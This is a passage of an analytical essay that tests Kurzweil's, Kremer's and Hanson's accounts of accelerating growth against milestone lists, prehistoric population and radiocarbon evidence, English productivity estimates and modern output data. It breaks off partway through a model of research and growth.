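Kurzweil is the best-known writer to claim that change has accelerated continuously since long before humans existed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his law as an exponential trend in technological progress, from which he concludes that a "Singularity" is inevitable. He expects that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 and that people will merge with machine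 intelligence by 2045.

Part of his evidence is a graph that plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. For one version he used a list of 27 milestones by the forecaster Theodore Modis, which runs from the first stars of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the Internet and the human genome, five years before 2000.

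The historian Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted an equation to Modis's dates:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

Here *t* is the year. The curve is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. On this curve, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029.

A list can produce this curve even if change was steady. Suppose important changes happened at a constant rate of *c* per year, and the compiler includes a change from *T* years ago with probability *k*/*T* because older events seem less distinct. The list will then contain *ck*/*T* events per year, which is the same hyperbola, ending at the compiler's time.

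Something like this seems to have happened in Modis's list. One entry covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over more than 200 million years. The last hundred years have three entries. Describing the Cambrian in as much detail as the twentieth century would produce a very different graph.

Kurzweil's plotting method also helps straighten the line. The gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time from that milestone to the present, so no point can lie far above the line. A point lies far below it only if two old milestones are close together, and people who compile milestone lists tend to merge those into one.

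Korotayev reports that his curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation, but a high figure is almost unavoidable when the dates span such a wide range. In Modis's list, the gap after a milestone ranges from 34 to 90 percent of the time left until 2000. These differences are hard to see on a graph that runs from decades to billions of years. If the gaps typically differed from the line by a factor of two, the line would still account for more than 98 percent of the variation in their logarithms.

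The older milestones don't show that the year 2000 was special either. If someone in 1400 had drawn the graph using Modis's first 22 milestones, the line would have been about as straight, and history would have seemed to be building to a climax in the late Middle Ages. The last five gaps would have been 47, 44, 59, 57 and 54 percent of the time left until 1400. The same gaps are 46, 43, 55, 50 and 41 percent of the time left until 2000.

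Kurzweil's defence is that other people's lists give the same result. He collected more than a dozen, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and most of them had nothing to do with acceleration. Korotayev makes a stronger version of this argument. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work or using any of the same sources. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date in both lists. Yet Panov's dates fit almost the same equation, with the singularity in 2027 instead of 2029. Korotayev thinks this indicates a real regularity in the evolution of life and society.

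The sources are independent, so copying can't explain why the two lists agree, but a shared point of view could. Both men compiled their lists around 2000 and traced the history that led to themselves. Their lists cover all of life at first, then mostly apes and early humans, then cities and empires, and finally industry. A list that followed the ancestors of beetles would probably have few entries for the past million years. The two lists have very few events in common, so the curve they agree on may reflect the compilers' place in history more than what happened.

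The equation also makes a prediction. It implies about five new milestones between 2000 and late 2026, with almost one a year by the end of that period. Smartphones, gene editing and large language models might be three of them, but nobody has a rule for deciding whether they rank with writing or the steam engine. (Korotayev himself expects the pace of change to slow after the singularity date.)

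A list of milestones needs one standard throughout. It could, for example, count each doubling of energy per person in Morris's Western core. Starting from 4,000 kilocalories in 14,000 BCE, the first doubling took about 9,000 years, the second 2,750 and the third 3,950. If growth was even within each century, the next two took about 160 and 80 years. Growth in energy use clearly sped up in the long run, but these five intervals do not shrink as regularly as the milestone graphs suggest, and the pattern looks more like a break after 1700.

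### One fast technology in a slow economy

Kurzweil also supports his law with graphs of individual technologies, such as memory per dollar, processor clock speed and the number of Internet hosts. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he seems to have picked technologies that fit the law and left out the many that don't. Clock speed has risen little since the mid-2000s.

Even a technology that really does improve quickly may have little effect on the total. Suppose an economy spends 2 percent of its income on computing, which improves by 41 percent a year, while everything else improves by 1 percent. Overall growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending:

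0.02 × 41 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.8 percent a year

The weight may also change. As computing becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but perhaps not enough to keep their spending on it constant. Its share of spending then shrinks, and so does its contribution to growth. If a builder takes 100 days to build a house and spends 5 of them on drawings and calculations, the best possible computer cuts the total to 95. After that, faster chips make no difference to the number of houses built.

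Hanson's CES formula covers this case too. When the power *a* is negative, each part of the economy needs the other, and the slower one holds back the whole. If *a* is −1 and two parts start with equal weight, the faster part's weight falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent once it has grown a hundred times as much as the other. When *a* is positive, the faster part gains weight and eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows. A graph of computer chips alone can't show whether *a* is negative or positive, because that depends on how much of the other work computers can take over.

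### The impression that life is changing faster

Many people feel that change is speeding up, whatever the growth figures show. In the interview *Whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris accepted that someone could argue from industrial economies that growth and innovation are slowing. He thinks this is wrong because people are creating technologies that will change what it means to be human, and their effects don't yet show in the growth figures. This is a forecast that present data can't confirm.

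Steady growth can create the same impression, since the latest doubling always adds as much output as all the growth before it. A better test would be to compare how many years products from different decades took to spread from a tenth of households to half. The telephone needed a wire to every house, while an app spreads among people who already own a phone, so the app's faster spread is partly due to earlier investment. It would be fairer to compare products that cost households a similar share of their income and needed similar amounts of new equipment.

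Another possible measure is how quickly the mix of occupations changes. Turnover is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of all workers over a decade. If farm workers fall from 40 to 30 percent, factory workers rise from 20 to 30 percent and other shares stay the same, turnover is 10 percent. The categories must stay the same, because a census that splits "clerk" into six job titles raises measured turnover even if nobody's work has changed.

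Both measures could accelerate while output grows at a constant rate. People would then be right that products and jobs come and go faster, but wrong to conclude that the economy's growth rate is rising. Both measures also require detailed records, so researchers can use them to test people's impression only for recent times.

### Matching the measure to the question

Total output is the right measure for deciding between steady eras and continuous acceleration, because both theories are about what makes the whole economy grow. Population can replace it before about 1800. Morris's energy figures are a useful check on particular periods, since much of the evidence for them, such as crops, houses and traces of pollution in ice, does not depend on population estimates. His full index is better suited to showing which region was ahead at a given time, which is what he built it to do.

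Output per person, life expectancy and people's possessions are the measures to use for judging when life improved, and they show a much flatter past. Adoption times and occupational turnover come closest to measuring how disruptive the present is. Milestone lists can illustrate a theory of history, but they can test one only if someone decides in advance what counts as a milestone.

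## Whether growth was steady among foragers and farmers

To tell whether growth was steady within each era or accelerating throughout, we need population figures for the long periods before 1700. Hardly anyone counted people then, so most of the figures in use are guesses.

### Where the early population figures come from

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) compares six sets of population estimates, drawing partly on notes by Garfinkel and Roodman. All six use what Newberry calls educated guesswork, which can be very loose but at its most careful means adding up specialists' regional estimates and adjusting them for stated reasons. For the time before 10,000 BC, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones reasoned partly from how densely gorillas live today. They joked in their 1978 atlas that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the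 sky".

Kremer took most of his figures from that atlas and his oldest ones from Edward Deevey, and Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps. HYDE, a widely used database of historical population, is nearly identical to the atlas until the mid-twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones had relied heavily on estimates from decades earlier. Agreement between these series is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

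Some of the guesses also assume steady growth, which is the point in dispute. The demographer John Durand graded Colin Clark's estimates, published in an earlier book, from A to D. Most got a D, which meant that Clark had no data for that place and time and had assumed a rate of growth. Jean-Noël Biraben, who compiled another of the six sets, wrote that he drew a curve through the published figures for each country and extended it into the past. Figures produced in these ways will show smooth growth even if actual growth was uneven.

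Records for China are better. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano called the Chinese series the only one that should count as evidence on its own. He expected Roodman's model to fit it better than separate exponentials would, but he didn't report testing this. Garfinkel found that the best-grounded data conflicted at least weakly with hyperbolic growth.

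### Two endpoints for two million years

The forager doubling time of about a quarter of a million years is calculated from two figures, 10,000 people at the start of the era and 4 million at the end. Errors in either figure have a limited effect. If the era began with 100,000 people, the population doubled 5.3 times in two million years instead of 8.6, and the average doubling time was about 380,000 years, which is still extremely slow growth.

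Very little is known about the path between the endpoints. Hanson's series has one figure in between, the Weiss estimate that Roodman disputed. According to the 2025 review *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, much of what people believe about population in the Pleistocene (the epoch that ended with the last ice age) is "rather speculative". Site counts and deposit thicknesses are hard to interpret, and radiocarbon dating reaches back only about 50,000 years, the last 2.5 percent of Hanson's foraging era.

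### How radiocarbon dates stand in for people

Plants and animals take in radioactive carbon-14 while they are alive, and it decays at a known rate after they die. A laboratory can therefore estimate the age of charcoal from a hearth or of a bone from a meal. More people leave more hearths and bones, so a period with many dated remains probably had more people than a period with few.

Each measurement gives a spread of possible calendar years. Archaeologists add up the spreads from hundreds or thousands of samples to get a curve called a summed probability distribution, whose height indicates relative population. They can't use it to work out how many people there were, but they can calculate growth rates from relative population alone.

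Several things besides population affect the curve. Old remains rot and wash away, which makes early populations look too small and later growth too fast. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has also varied, so converting radiocarbon dates to calendar years produces artificial peaks and troughs. Archaeologists also date some sites much more thoroughly than others. *A model of long-term population growth* (2024), which applies the method to western Argentina, groups the dates from each site so that one heavily studied place doesn't count many times over.

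Small populations are easy to miss. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (2026) simulated the arrival of people in a new region and drew 30 dates from each simulated record. The oldest date was typically 486 years after the arrival. The first farmers in a region may be just as hard to find.

More fundamentally, Christiano doubts that radiocarbon can track changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind, as happened when foragers became farmers. Suppose farmers left twice as much datable material per person, and a region switched to farming over a thousand years. The radiocarbon curve would then show extra growth of 0.07 percent a year with no change in population. That is as large as the growth rates archaeologists are trying to measure. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are practically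 useless for choosing between hyperbolic growth and separate jumps.

### Foragers in Wyoming and farmers in Europe

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) is the most direct challenge to the idea that farming sped up growth. It uses 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Earlier studies had found about the same rate in Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, in Australia, and in North America as a whole.

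The correction for lost remains affects the result, but not decisively. In the formula that Zahid and colleagues used, material from 13,000 years ago is about 42 percent as likely to survive as material from 6,000 years ago. Without the correction, estimated growth is 0.053 percent a year, which amounts to 41-fold growth over 7,000 years, compared with 18-fold with the correction.

Bettinger (2016) welcomed the finding in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*. Kelly told Wyoming Public Media that the only big change in human population history may have come in the nineteenth century (*UW Archeologists Co-Author Study Challenging Common Knowledge On Population Growth*). If he is right, Hanson's first jump did not happen when farming began.

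There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers fitted their curve to the stretch of the record that looked exponential. The record then levels off and declines, and even if it had stayed flat for the next 3,000 years, average growth over the whole 10,000 years would have been about 0.03 percent. They also compared their result with HYDE, which gives 0.043 percent for the whole world, and described this as a completely independent check. HYDE doesn't use radiocarbon counts, but its early figures are mostly the old guesses, with a stated error of 100 percent. Finally, people had not been in the Americas for long and the climate was warming, so the forager population there may have grown unusually fast.

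European cemeteries suggest that farming did speed up population growth. A population with many births buries many children, so archaeologists can use the share of young skeletons to estimate fertility. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) found signs of faster growth after farming arrived, in both skeletons and radiocarbon dates. But Zahid and colleagues point out that cemeteries can't show how much death rates changed. *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (Page, Viguier and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers associate the change to farming with more illness and death as well as faster growth.

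Genetic evidence is divided too. Geneticists estimate when mutations found in living people arose and infer from this when the population was expanding. A 2011 study cited by Newberry found that farming populations grew about five times as fast as foragers had in their earlier expansions. Other studies, cited by Zahid and colleagues, put the major expansions before farming. Even the fivefold figure is far below the 250-fold jump in Hanson's model, because the study compares farmers with foragers during expansions rather than with the foragers' average over two million years.

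A recent study seems to favour the farmers, but its design helps them. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled Denmark, eastern Spain and the Japanese island of Kyushu as places where two groups competed for the same land:

d*H*/d*t* = *g*_H · *H* · (1 − *H*/*K*_H) − *d*_H · *H* · *F*

d*F*/d*t* = *g*_F · *F* · (1 − *F*/*K*_F) + *η* · *d*_H · *H* · *F* − *d*_F · *H* · *F*

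*H* and *F* are the numbers of foragers and farmers, and each *K* is the most foragers or farmers the region could support. Each *g* is a group's growth rate when land is plentiful, and each *d* measures one group's losses from contact with the other. *η* is the share of the foragers' losses that comes from foragers becoming farmers.

The best-fitting growth rates were below 1 percent a year for foragers in all three regions and higher for farmers. But the researchers had allowed only rates of 0.1 to 2.2 percent for foragers, against 1.5 to 3.5 percent for farmers, with up to 3.5 points more for immigration, so farmers could hardly have come out slower. Each region also had only 58 to 102 dates, and the results describe a few centuries in which farmers were filling new land. Growth of 2 percent a year could not have lasted, since it would have turned a thousand farmers into more than 20 billion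 in less than nine centuries.

Farming could have caused fast growth for a while but left the long-run average almost unchanged. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* used 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean. Activity began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 600 years later, and then declined for roughly a thousand years. Someone who measured only the rise would conclude that farming had transformed growth, but an average over the whole period would show a much smaller effect. This may explain why the cemetery studies and the long radiocarbon averages seem to disagree.

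### Fast growth that adds up to almost none

At 0.04 percent a year, a population doubles more than 1,100 times in two million years. The forager population actually doubled fewer than nine times, which would take only about 15,000 years at that rate. Its size must therefore have stayed flat for more than 99 percent of the time, or repeated crashes must have wiped out its gains. Losing a third of the population every thousand years would cancel growth of 0.04 percent.

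Foragers in recent times have grown much faster than that. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (2026) gives rates of 1.38 percent a year for the Hadza of Tanzania and 0.17 percent for the !Kung of southern Africa, and describes rates above 1 percent as typical. A group growing by 1 percent a year would have to lose half its members about every 70 years to stay the same size on average. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, argue that such disasters are needed to explain why populations that could grow this fast stayed so small for so long.

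Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, looked for population swings in tax records of the Sámi, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering in northern Norway and Finland in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Sámi population grew by 1 to 3 percent a year in good times and then fell sharply. War parties caused one collapse around 1580. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people at the time complained of hunger and a shortage of game.

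Radiocarbon dates would probably miss short booms and crashes in population. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and used them to build the usual population curve. The booms and crashes disappeared, and the curve followed only the average population, which depended on the environment's food supply. They conclude that slow growth in the radiocarbon record reflects a slow rise in the number of people the land could feed.

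This view makes the finding in Wyoming and Colorado easier to understand. Zahid and colleagues calculate that women there needed an average of about 4.11 births to sustain growth of 0.04 percent a year, and that 4.15 births would have doubled that rate. No society could keep births and deaths so finely balanced for 7,000 years by chance. Something must have pushed the population back whenever it grew too large, and a limited food supply would do that.

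If food set the limit, "steady growth" is a poor description of the foraging era. Growth could have averaged 0.0003 percent a year without any population ever growing at close to that rate. Hanson's account requires at least that the average was similar from one stretch of a few hundred thousand years to the next, and nobody has population figures good enough to check this. Growth after the last ice age was also more than 100 times the long-run average, even where people did not farm. Hanson could answer that this was the upswing of one of the 100,000-year climate cycles he associates with foragers, and that the next ice age would have reversed it. That is possible, but his steady rate would then be an average over cycles that the data don't show.

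Kremer's model fits this era no better. If the environment determined the number of foragers, a larger population didn't make growth faster. Better weapons, boats or clothing would also have let more people survive, but the evidence can't separate their effect from the climate's.

### What one figure for AD 1 can change

The farming era has more population figures, but the case for acceleration within it depends heavily on one of them. Christiano starts from roughly five-fold population growth between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, the previous 10,000 years would have contained about 5.9 periods of five-fold growth (10,000/1,700), and the population would have grown about 13,000-fold (5^5.9). Nobody thinks the increase was anywhere near that large, so growth must have been slower before AD 1.

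DeLong's estimates of output do rise about five-fold. Kremer's population figures rise only 3.6-fold, from 170 million to 610 million, but the argument still works. At that growth rate, population would have multiplied by about 1,800 over the earlier period, whereas Kremer's figures rise about 42-fold, from 4 million to 170 million.

The figure for AD 1 is the weak point, and Christiano thinks it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A higher figure would mean more growth before AD 1 and less afterwards. The table keeps Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 1700 and changes only the AD 1 figure.

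| People in AD 1 | Growth before AD 1, % a year | Growth from AD 1 to 1700, % a year | Earlier growth implied by the later rate | Earlier growth in the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1,800-fold | 42-fold |
| 250 million | 0.041 | 0.052 | 190-fold | 62-fold |
| 300 million | 0.043 | 0.042 | 65-fold | 75-fold |

The growth rate doubled after AD 1 if 170 million people were alive then, but hardly changed if 300 million were. The population estimate for 10,000 BC matters much less, because any error in it is spread over 10,000 years. Raising that estimate from 4 million to 8 million would lower the growth rate before AD 1 by only 0.007 percentage points.

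These figures can also be put into the hyperbolic equation, in which *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. With 170 million people in AD 1, a *B* of about 0.26 reproduces the figures for all three dates. With 300 million, *B* is about zero, which means steady growth, as Hanson proposes. Both values are well below the *B* of 1 in Kremer's basic model.

Garfinkel's regression used all the dates up to 1700 and gave a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both values. Christiano thought a regression on growth rates was a bad method here because it picks up so much noise, and he preferred to compare dates as far apart as possible. Garfinkel replied that one unusually fast millennium could be chance, so the test should be whether steady growth with random variation can explain the figures. He added that with data this bad, the point may not matter much.

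Christiano accepted that, without a reliable figure for AD 1, there is very little evidence of acceleration between 10,000 BC and 1500. He added that the same figures had been one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, because they showed slower growth between AD 1 and 1500 than Roodman's model predicts. Discarding them therefore weakens the evidence both for and against continuous acceleration.

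### How sudden the start of farming was

People began to domesticate plants and animals about 12,000 years ago, around the start of the present warm period. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025) counts about a dozen places where this happened independently, at different times. Farming reached eastern Spain around 5600 BC, Denmark around 4000 BC and Kyushu around 1000 BC. It had stopped just south of Denmark for more than a millennium before spreading there.

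Within a region, the change from foraging to farming could be quick. In the model by Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, farmers outnumbered foragers after about 175 years in eastern Spain, 417 in Kyushu and 458 in Denmark. Foragers disappeared from eastern Spain after about 340 years, but in more than half of the simulations for Denmark, some remained at the end of the period studied. Growth did not always speed up as soon as farming began. In Kyushu, it sped up about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

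In Europe, farming spread mostly because farmers moved. According to Penn State, a team led by its doctoral student Troy LaPolice found that only about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager to farming each year. This fits Hanson's picture of a new economy that grows beside an old one and displaces it. But farmers could have replaced foragers without a higher long-run growth rate. They only had to support more people on the same land, and their population would then grow quickly in each new region until it was full.

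Climate is the simplest explanation for why foragers did not start farming much earlier. The present warm period has been warmer and more stable than the ice age before it, with more carbon dioxide in the air, all of which helps crops. A shared change in climate would also explain why people in unconnected regions took up farming within a few thousand years of one another, after hundreds of thousands of years without it. But climate can't be the whole explanation, since there is no sign of farming in the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago. People then may have lacked some of the necessary knowledge, or been too few.

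Population growth may also have come before farming. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) used radiocarbon dates from the area around the seven sites with the region's earliest domesticated plants, and it presents farming there as partly a response to population growth. That would fit both Kremer's view that a larger population leads to new methods and Hanson's view that a new growth mode needs an economy of a certain size. If climate was the main cause, the timing of farming had little to do with the size of the population or the economy.

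Whether the shift to farming was a jump depends on how fast foragers were already growing. Farming took about 9,000 years to spread from its first centres to Kyushu. If foragers doubled every 230,000 years, that spread took a small fraction of one doubling time, and the growth rate rose more than 200-fold to reach Hanson's farming rate of about 0.08 percent a year. If they doubled every 1,700 years, as Zahid and colleagues found, the spread took more than five doubling times, and the growth rate rose only twofold. Most of the increase would then have come before farming, either when the ice age ended or during earlier expansions that nobody has dated well.

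## Whether industry brought one jump and then steady growth

Historical records are much better after 1500, and some English ones go back to the thirteenth century, so the industrial era is a better test of the rival theories than the foraging or farming eras. If Hanson is right, the growth rate rose sharply within a few centuries and has been roughly steady since. If growth accelerates continuously, the rate should have been rising long before factories existed and should have kept rising afterwards.

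### Revising the growth of industrial Britain

In the 1960s, the standard estimates of British growth came from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who thought output had grown by about 2.1 percent a year between 1780 and 1801 and 3.1 percent between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley reduced these rates to about 1.3 and 2.0 percent, partly because older measures of industrial output gave too much weight to cotton, which grew extremely fast but made up a small part of the economy.

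*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) points out that slower growth during the Industrial Revolution implies more growth before it. For the same output in 1831, the revised growth rates imply an economy in 1780 about 60 percent larger than the older rates do.

In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) made annual estimates from what the economy produced. They estimated that income per person grew by 0.20 percent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48 percent a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870. The later rate is close to the Crafts and Harley figures. At those rates, income per person rose about 2.4-fold in the first 430 years and 2.3-fold in the next 170. Growth sped up, but much less than in the older account of a stagnant economy followed by a sudden revolution.

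This growth came in bursts. One of the two strong bursts was during the Black Death, when income per person rose because so many people had died that the survivors had more land each. Total output almost certainly fell, so this burst is not growth in Hanson's or Kremer's sense. The other strong burst came in the second half of the seventeenth century.

### When English productivity began to grow

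Bouscasse and colleagues tried to separate the effects of plague from real improvements in what people could produce. They start from the fact that wages fall when more people work the same land. In its simplest form, their equation is

*w* = *φ* + *a* − *α* · *l*

Here *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and *φ* is a constant. The number *α* measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. The researchers estimated it from the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. They found that *α* was 0.70, so a 10 percent fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 7 or 8 percent. They then counted any change in wages that population didn't explain as a change in productivity.

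Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose a lot. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of workers should have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

The researchers estimated productivity growth with several versions of the model:

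| Version | Before 1600, % a decade | 1600 to about 1810, % a decade | After 1810, % a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land matters less after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, because coal-burning steam engines could supply power without land for fodder or firewood. In that version, 1 percent more land would have raised output by about 0.54 percent before industrialisation but by only 0.29 percent in 1860. Much of the extra growth after 1810 then comes from escaping the limits of land rather than from productivity. Output still grew, so the low figure of 5 percent does not mean the Industrial Revolution was a small event. Workers did not gain at once, because rapid population growth made real wages fall slightly between 1730 and 1800.

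The table would show growth rising in steps in any case, because the method allows the average growth rate to change only twice, once in 1810 and once at some date between 1550 and 1800. Growth over shorter periods is more informative. In the simplest version, productivity grew by 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810. Most of the first rise in the growth rate therefore came early, and the rate then changed little for over a century, which is closer to a step than to a smooth curve.

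Both the date of this step and the growth rate before it are uncertain. The estimated chance that productivity growth began before 1640 is only 60 percent. For the centuries before 1600, the plausible range runs from a loss of 1 percent a decade to a gain of 2 percent. Kremer's theory, applied to world population figures, gives growth of about 0.4 percent a decade for 1200 to 1500, well within that range. England's productivity may not have been growing at all, or it may have been growing too slowly to detect.

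In the full model, population is also a less reliable stand-in for output than the long-run theories assume. Doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 116 to 354 years to recover half its losses, depending on the assumption about working days. So if productivity growth sped up, part of the gain could raise incomes for centuries before the population caught up. World population figures may therefore show the speed-up later and more gradually than it happened.

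### Wages, coal and the order of causes

Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to develop spinning machines, steam engines and coke furnaces. British wages were high in the eighteenth century because the economy had already grown in the seventeenth. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that Allen's theory helps to explain how growth continued, and why it turned towards coal, but not how it began.

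The Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown, is a popular explanation of British growth, but it also seems to come too late. In the simplest version of the model, productivity was already 34 percent higher in 1680 than in 1600. The researchers suggest looking at earlier developments, such as the spread of printing and literacy, the sale of monastery land under Henry VIII, and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Several of these developments happened at about the same time, so better dates alone can't show which mattered.

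Christiano's objection to coal as the tipping point was that growth had sped up before coal mattered. This is true of the world as a whole but less clearly true of England. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated the energy that people in England and Wales used, including food, fodder, firewood, wind and water:

| Year | Energy used, petajoules | Coal's share, % | Growth since the previous date, % a year |
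|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 11 | – |
| 1700 | 169 | 50 | 0.7 |
| 1750 | 231 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 517 | 79 | 1.6 |
| 1850 | 1,835 | 92 | 2.6 |

Coal already supplied half the energy in 1700, when steam engines had hardly come into use. People burned it for heat, which spared woodland and let London keep growing. Coal could therefore have contributed to growth in the seventeenth century, though in a different way from the engines and furnaces in Allen's account. The growth rate of energy use stayed almost constant for 190 years and then rose in each of the next two half-centuries, which suggests that the acceleration took about a century.

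### Why the world changed more slowly than its parts

The growth rate of world output is the average of each country's growth rate, weighted by its share of the total, so sudden changes in individual countries can look gradual in the world figure. Suppose countries that produce 2 percent of the world's output switch overnight from growing by 0.1 percent a year to 2 percent. A second group, which produced 28 percent at the start, makes the same switch a century later, and the remaining countries do so a century after that.

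World growth is 0.14 percent a year after the first switch and rises slowly to 0.32 percent over the next hundred years. It jumps to 0.8 percent when the second group joins, rises to 1.6 percent by the end of the second century, and reaches 2 percent when the last group joins. If dozens of countries joined at different times, the small steps would disappear too. The world total would then show two centuries of continuous acceleration, although no country had accelerated gradually.

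England took at least two centuries to go from almost no productivity growth to industrial rates. That is still quick enough to count as a jump, but because individual countries did not switch all at once, the spread of industry explains only part of the gradual rise in the world total.

The two explanations conflict most directly over the centuries from 1500 to 1800. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by about 0.06 percent a year between AD 1 and 1500, 0.18 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.39 percent in the eighteenth century. Supporters of continuous acceleration attribute this faster growth to a larger population, since it began well before industry could have had much effect. Hanson can treat the same centuries as the early part of a long transition, which lasts about 430 years in his preferred model.

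Hanson's reading is hard to defend if industry was the new way of growing. England had less than 1 percent of the world's people in 1700, so even very fast growth there would hardly have changed the world's growth rate. Most of the added population was in Asia and other places that had not begun to industrialise. Crops from the Americas explain part of the growth in these places, as Garfinkel says of China, and recovery from earlier wars and plagues may also explain part of it.

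New crops are also a problem for Kremer's theory. The theory implies that growth should speed up when two isolated populations can suddenly use each other's ideas, and maize and potatoes were inventions of a sort, by farmers in the Americas. But that speed-up would come from ships crossing the Atlantic, not from the gradual growth of either population, and it might not have happened if the two had stayed apart. The period is therefore better evidence that growth could speed up without industry than that it had been speeding up all along.

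### Growth since 1870

American income per person is the usual example of steady modern growth. Maddison's figures allow a comparison with the output of the whole world:

| Period | US income per person, % a year | World output, % a year | Doubling time of world output, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 38 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 1973–2001 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 23 |

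American growth stayed between 1.6 and 2.5 percent a year, with no upward trend, through two world wars, a depression, and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. From 2001 to 2019 it was little more than 1 percent.

Britain, the earlier leader, did speed up, with income per person growing by about 0.8 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 1.6 percent in the twentieth. Taken together, the leading economies seem to have accelerated until the late nineteenth century and then grown at a fairly constant rate for more than a hundred years. This pattern matches Hanson's description and is hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration.

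But Hanson's theory is about total output, and total American output has not grown steadily. It rose by almost 4 percent a year between 1870 and 1913, when immigrants were arriving and families were large, but by only about 2 percent a year in the first two decades of this century. Population growth also slowed, so income per person grew more steadily.

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Maddison's data showed "relatively steady" world growth from 1950 to 2003, and little support for the idea that growth had been accelerating recently. He was right about acceleration, but growth was steady only by a loose standard, since it slowed by more than a third after 1973. It then recovered to about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, while China and India were growing fast. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, and rebounded the next year. The International Monetary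 Fund estimates growth of a little above 3 percent a year for 2023 to 2025.

World output has doubled every 14 to 23 years since the Second World War. Hanson's 15 years is at the fast end of that range, unless one accepts DeLong's large allowance for new goods. Still, the growth rates in that range differ by a factor of only 1.6, far less than the 60-fold rise between farming and industry.

Under Roodman's equation for accelerating growth, the growth rate should have about tripled as world output rose between 1950 and 2003, but it fell. Hanson's own model of a slow transition also fails for this period, because it has growth rising from about 3.7 percent a year in 1950 to 5.5 percent in 2020. His looser description of a steady industrial era fits the period better than either equation.

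It has been a short test, though, with only about four doublings. World growth also looks steadier than growth in individual countries. Rich countries slowed after 1973, and poorer ones sped up as they adopted existing methods. Once the poorer countries have caught up, world growth should fall towards the pace of the leading countries.

### More researchers and the same growth

Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that American growth had not risen even though the number of researchers had. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) says that its author had long been bothered by this argument and had wondered whether something peculiar to the United States might have hidden the benefits of more research.

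The puzzle is easiest to state with an equation for technology, *A*, and the number of researchers, *L*:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L* · *A*^*φ*

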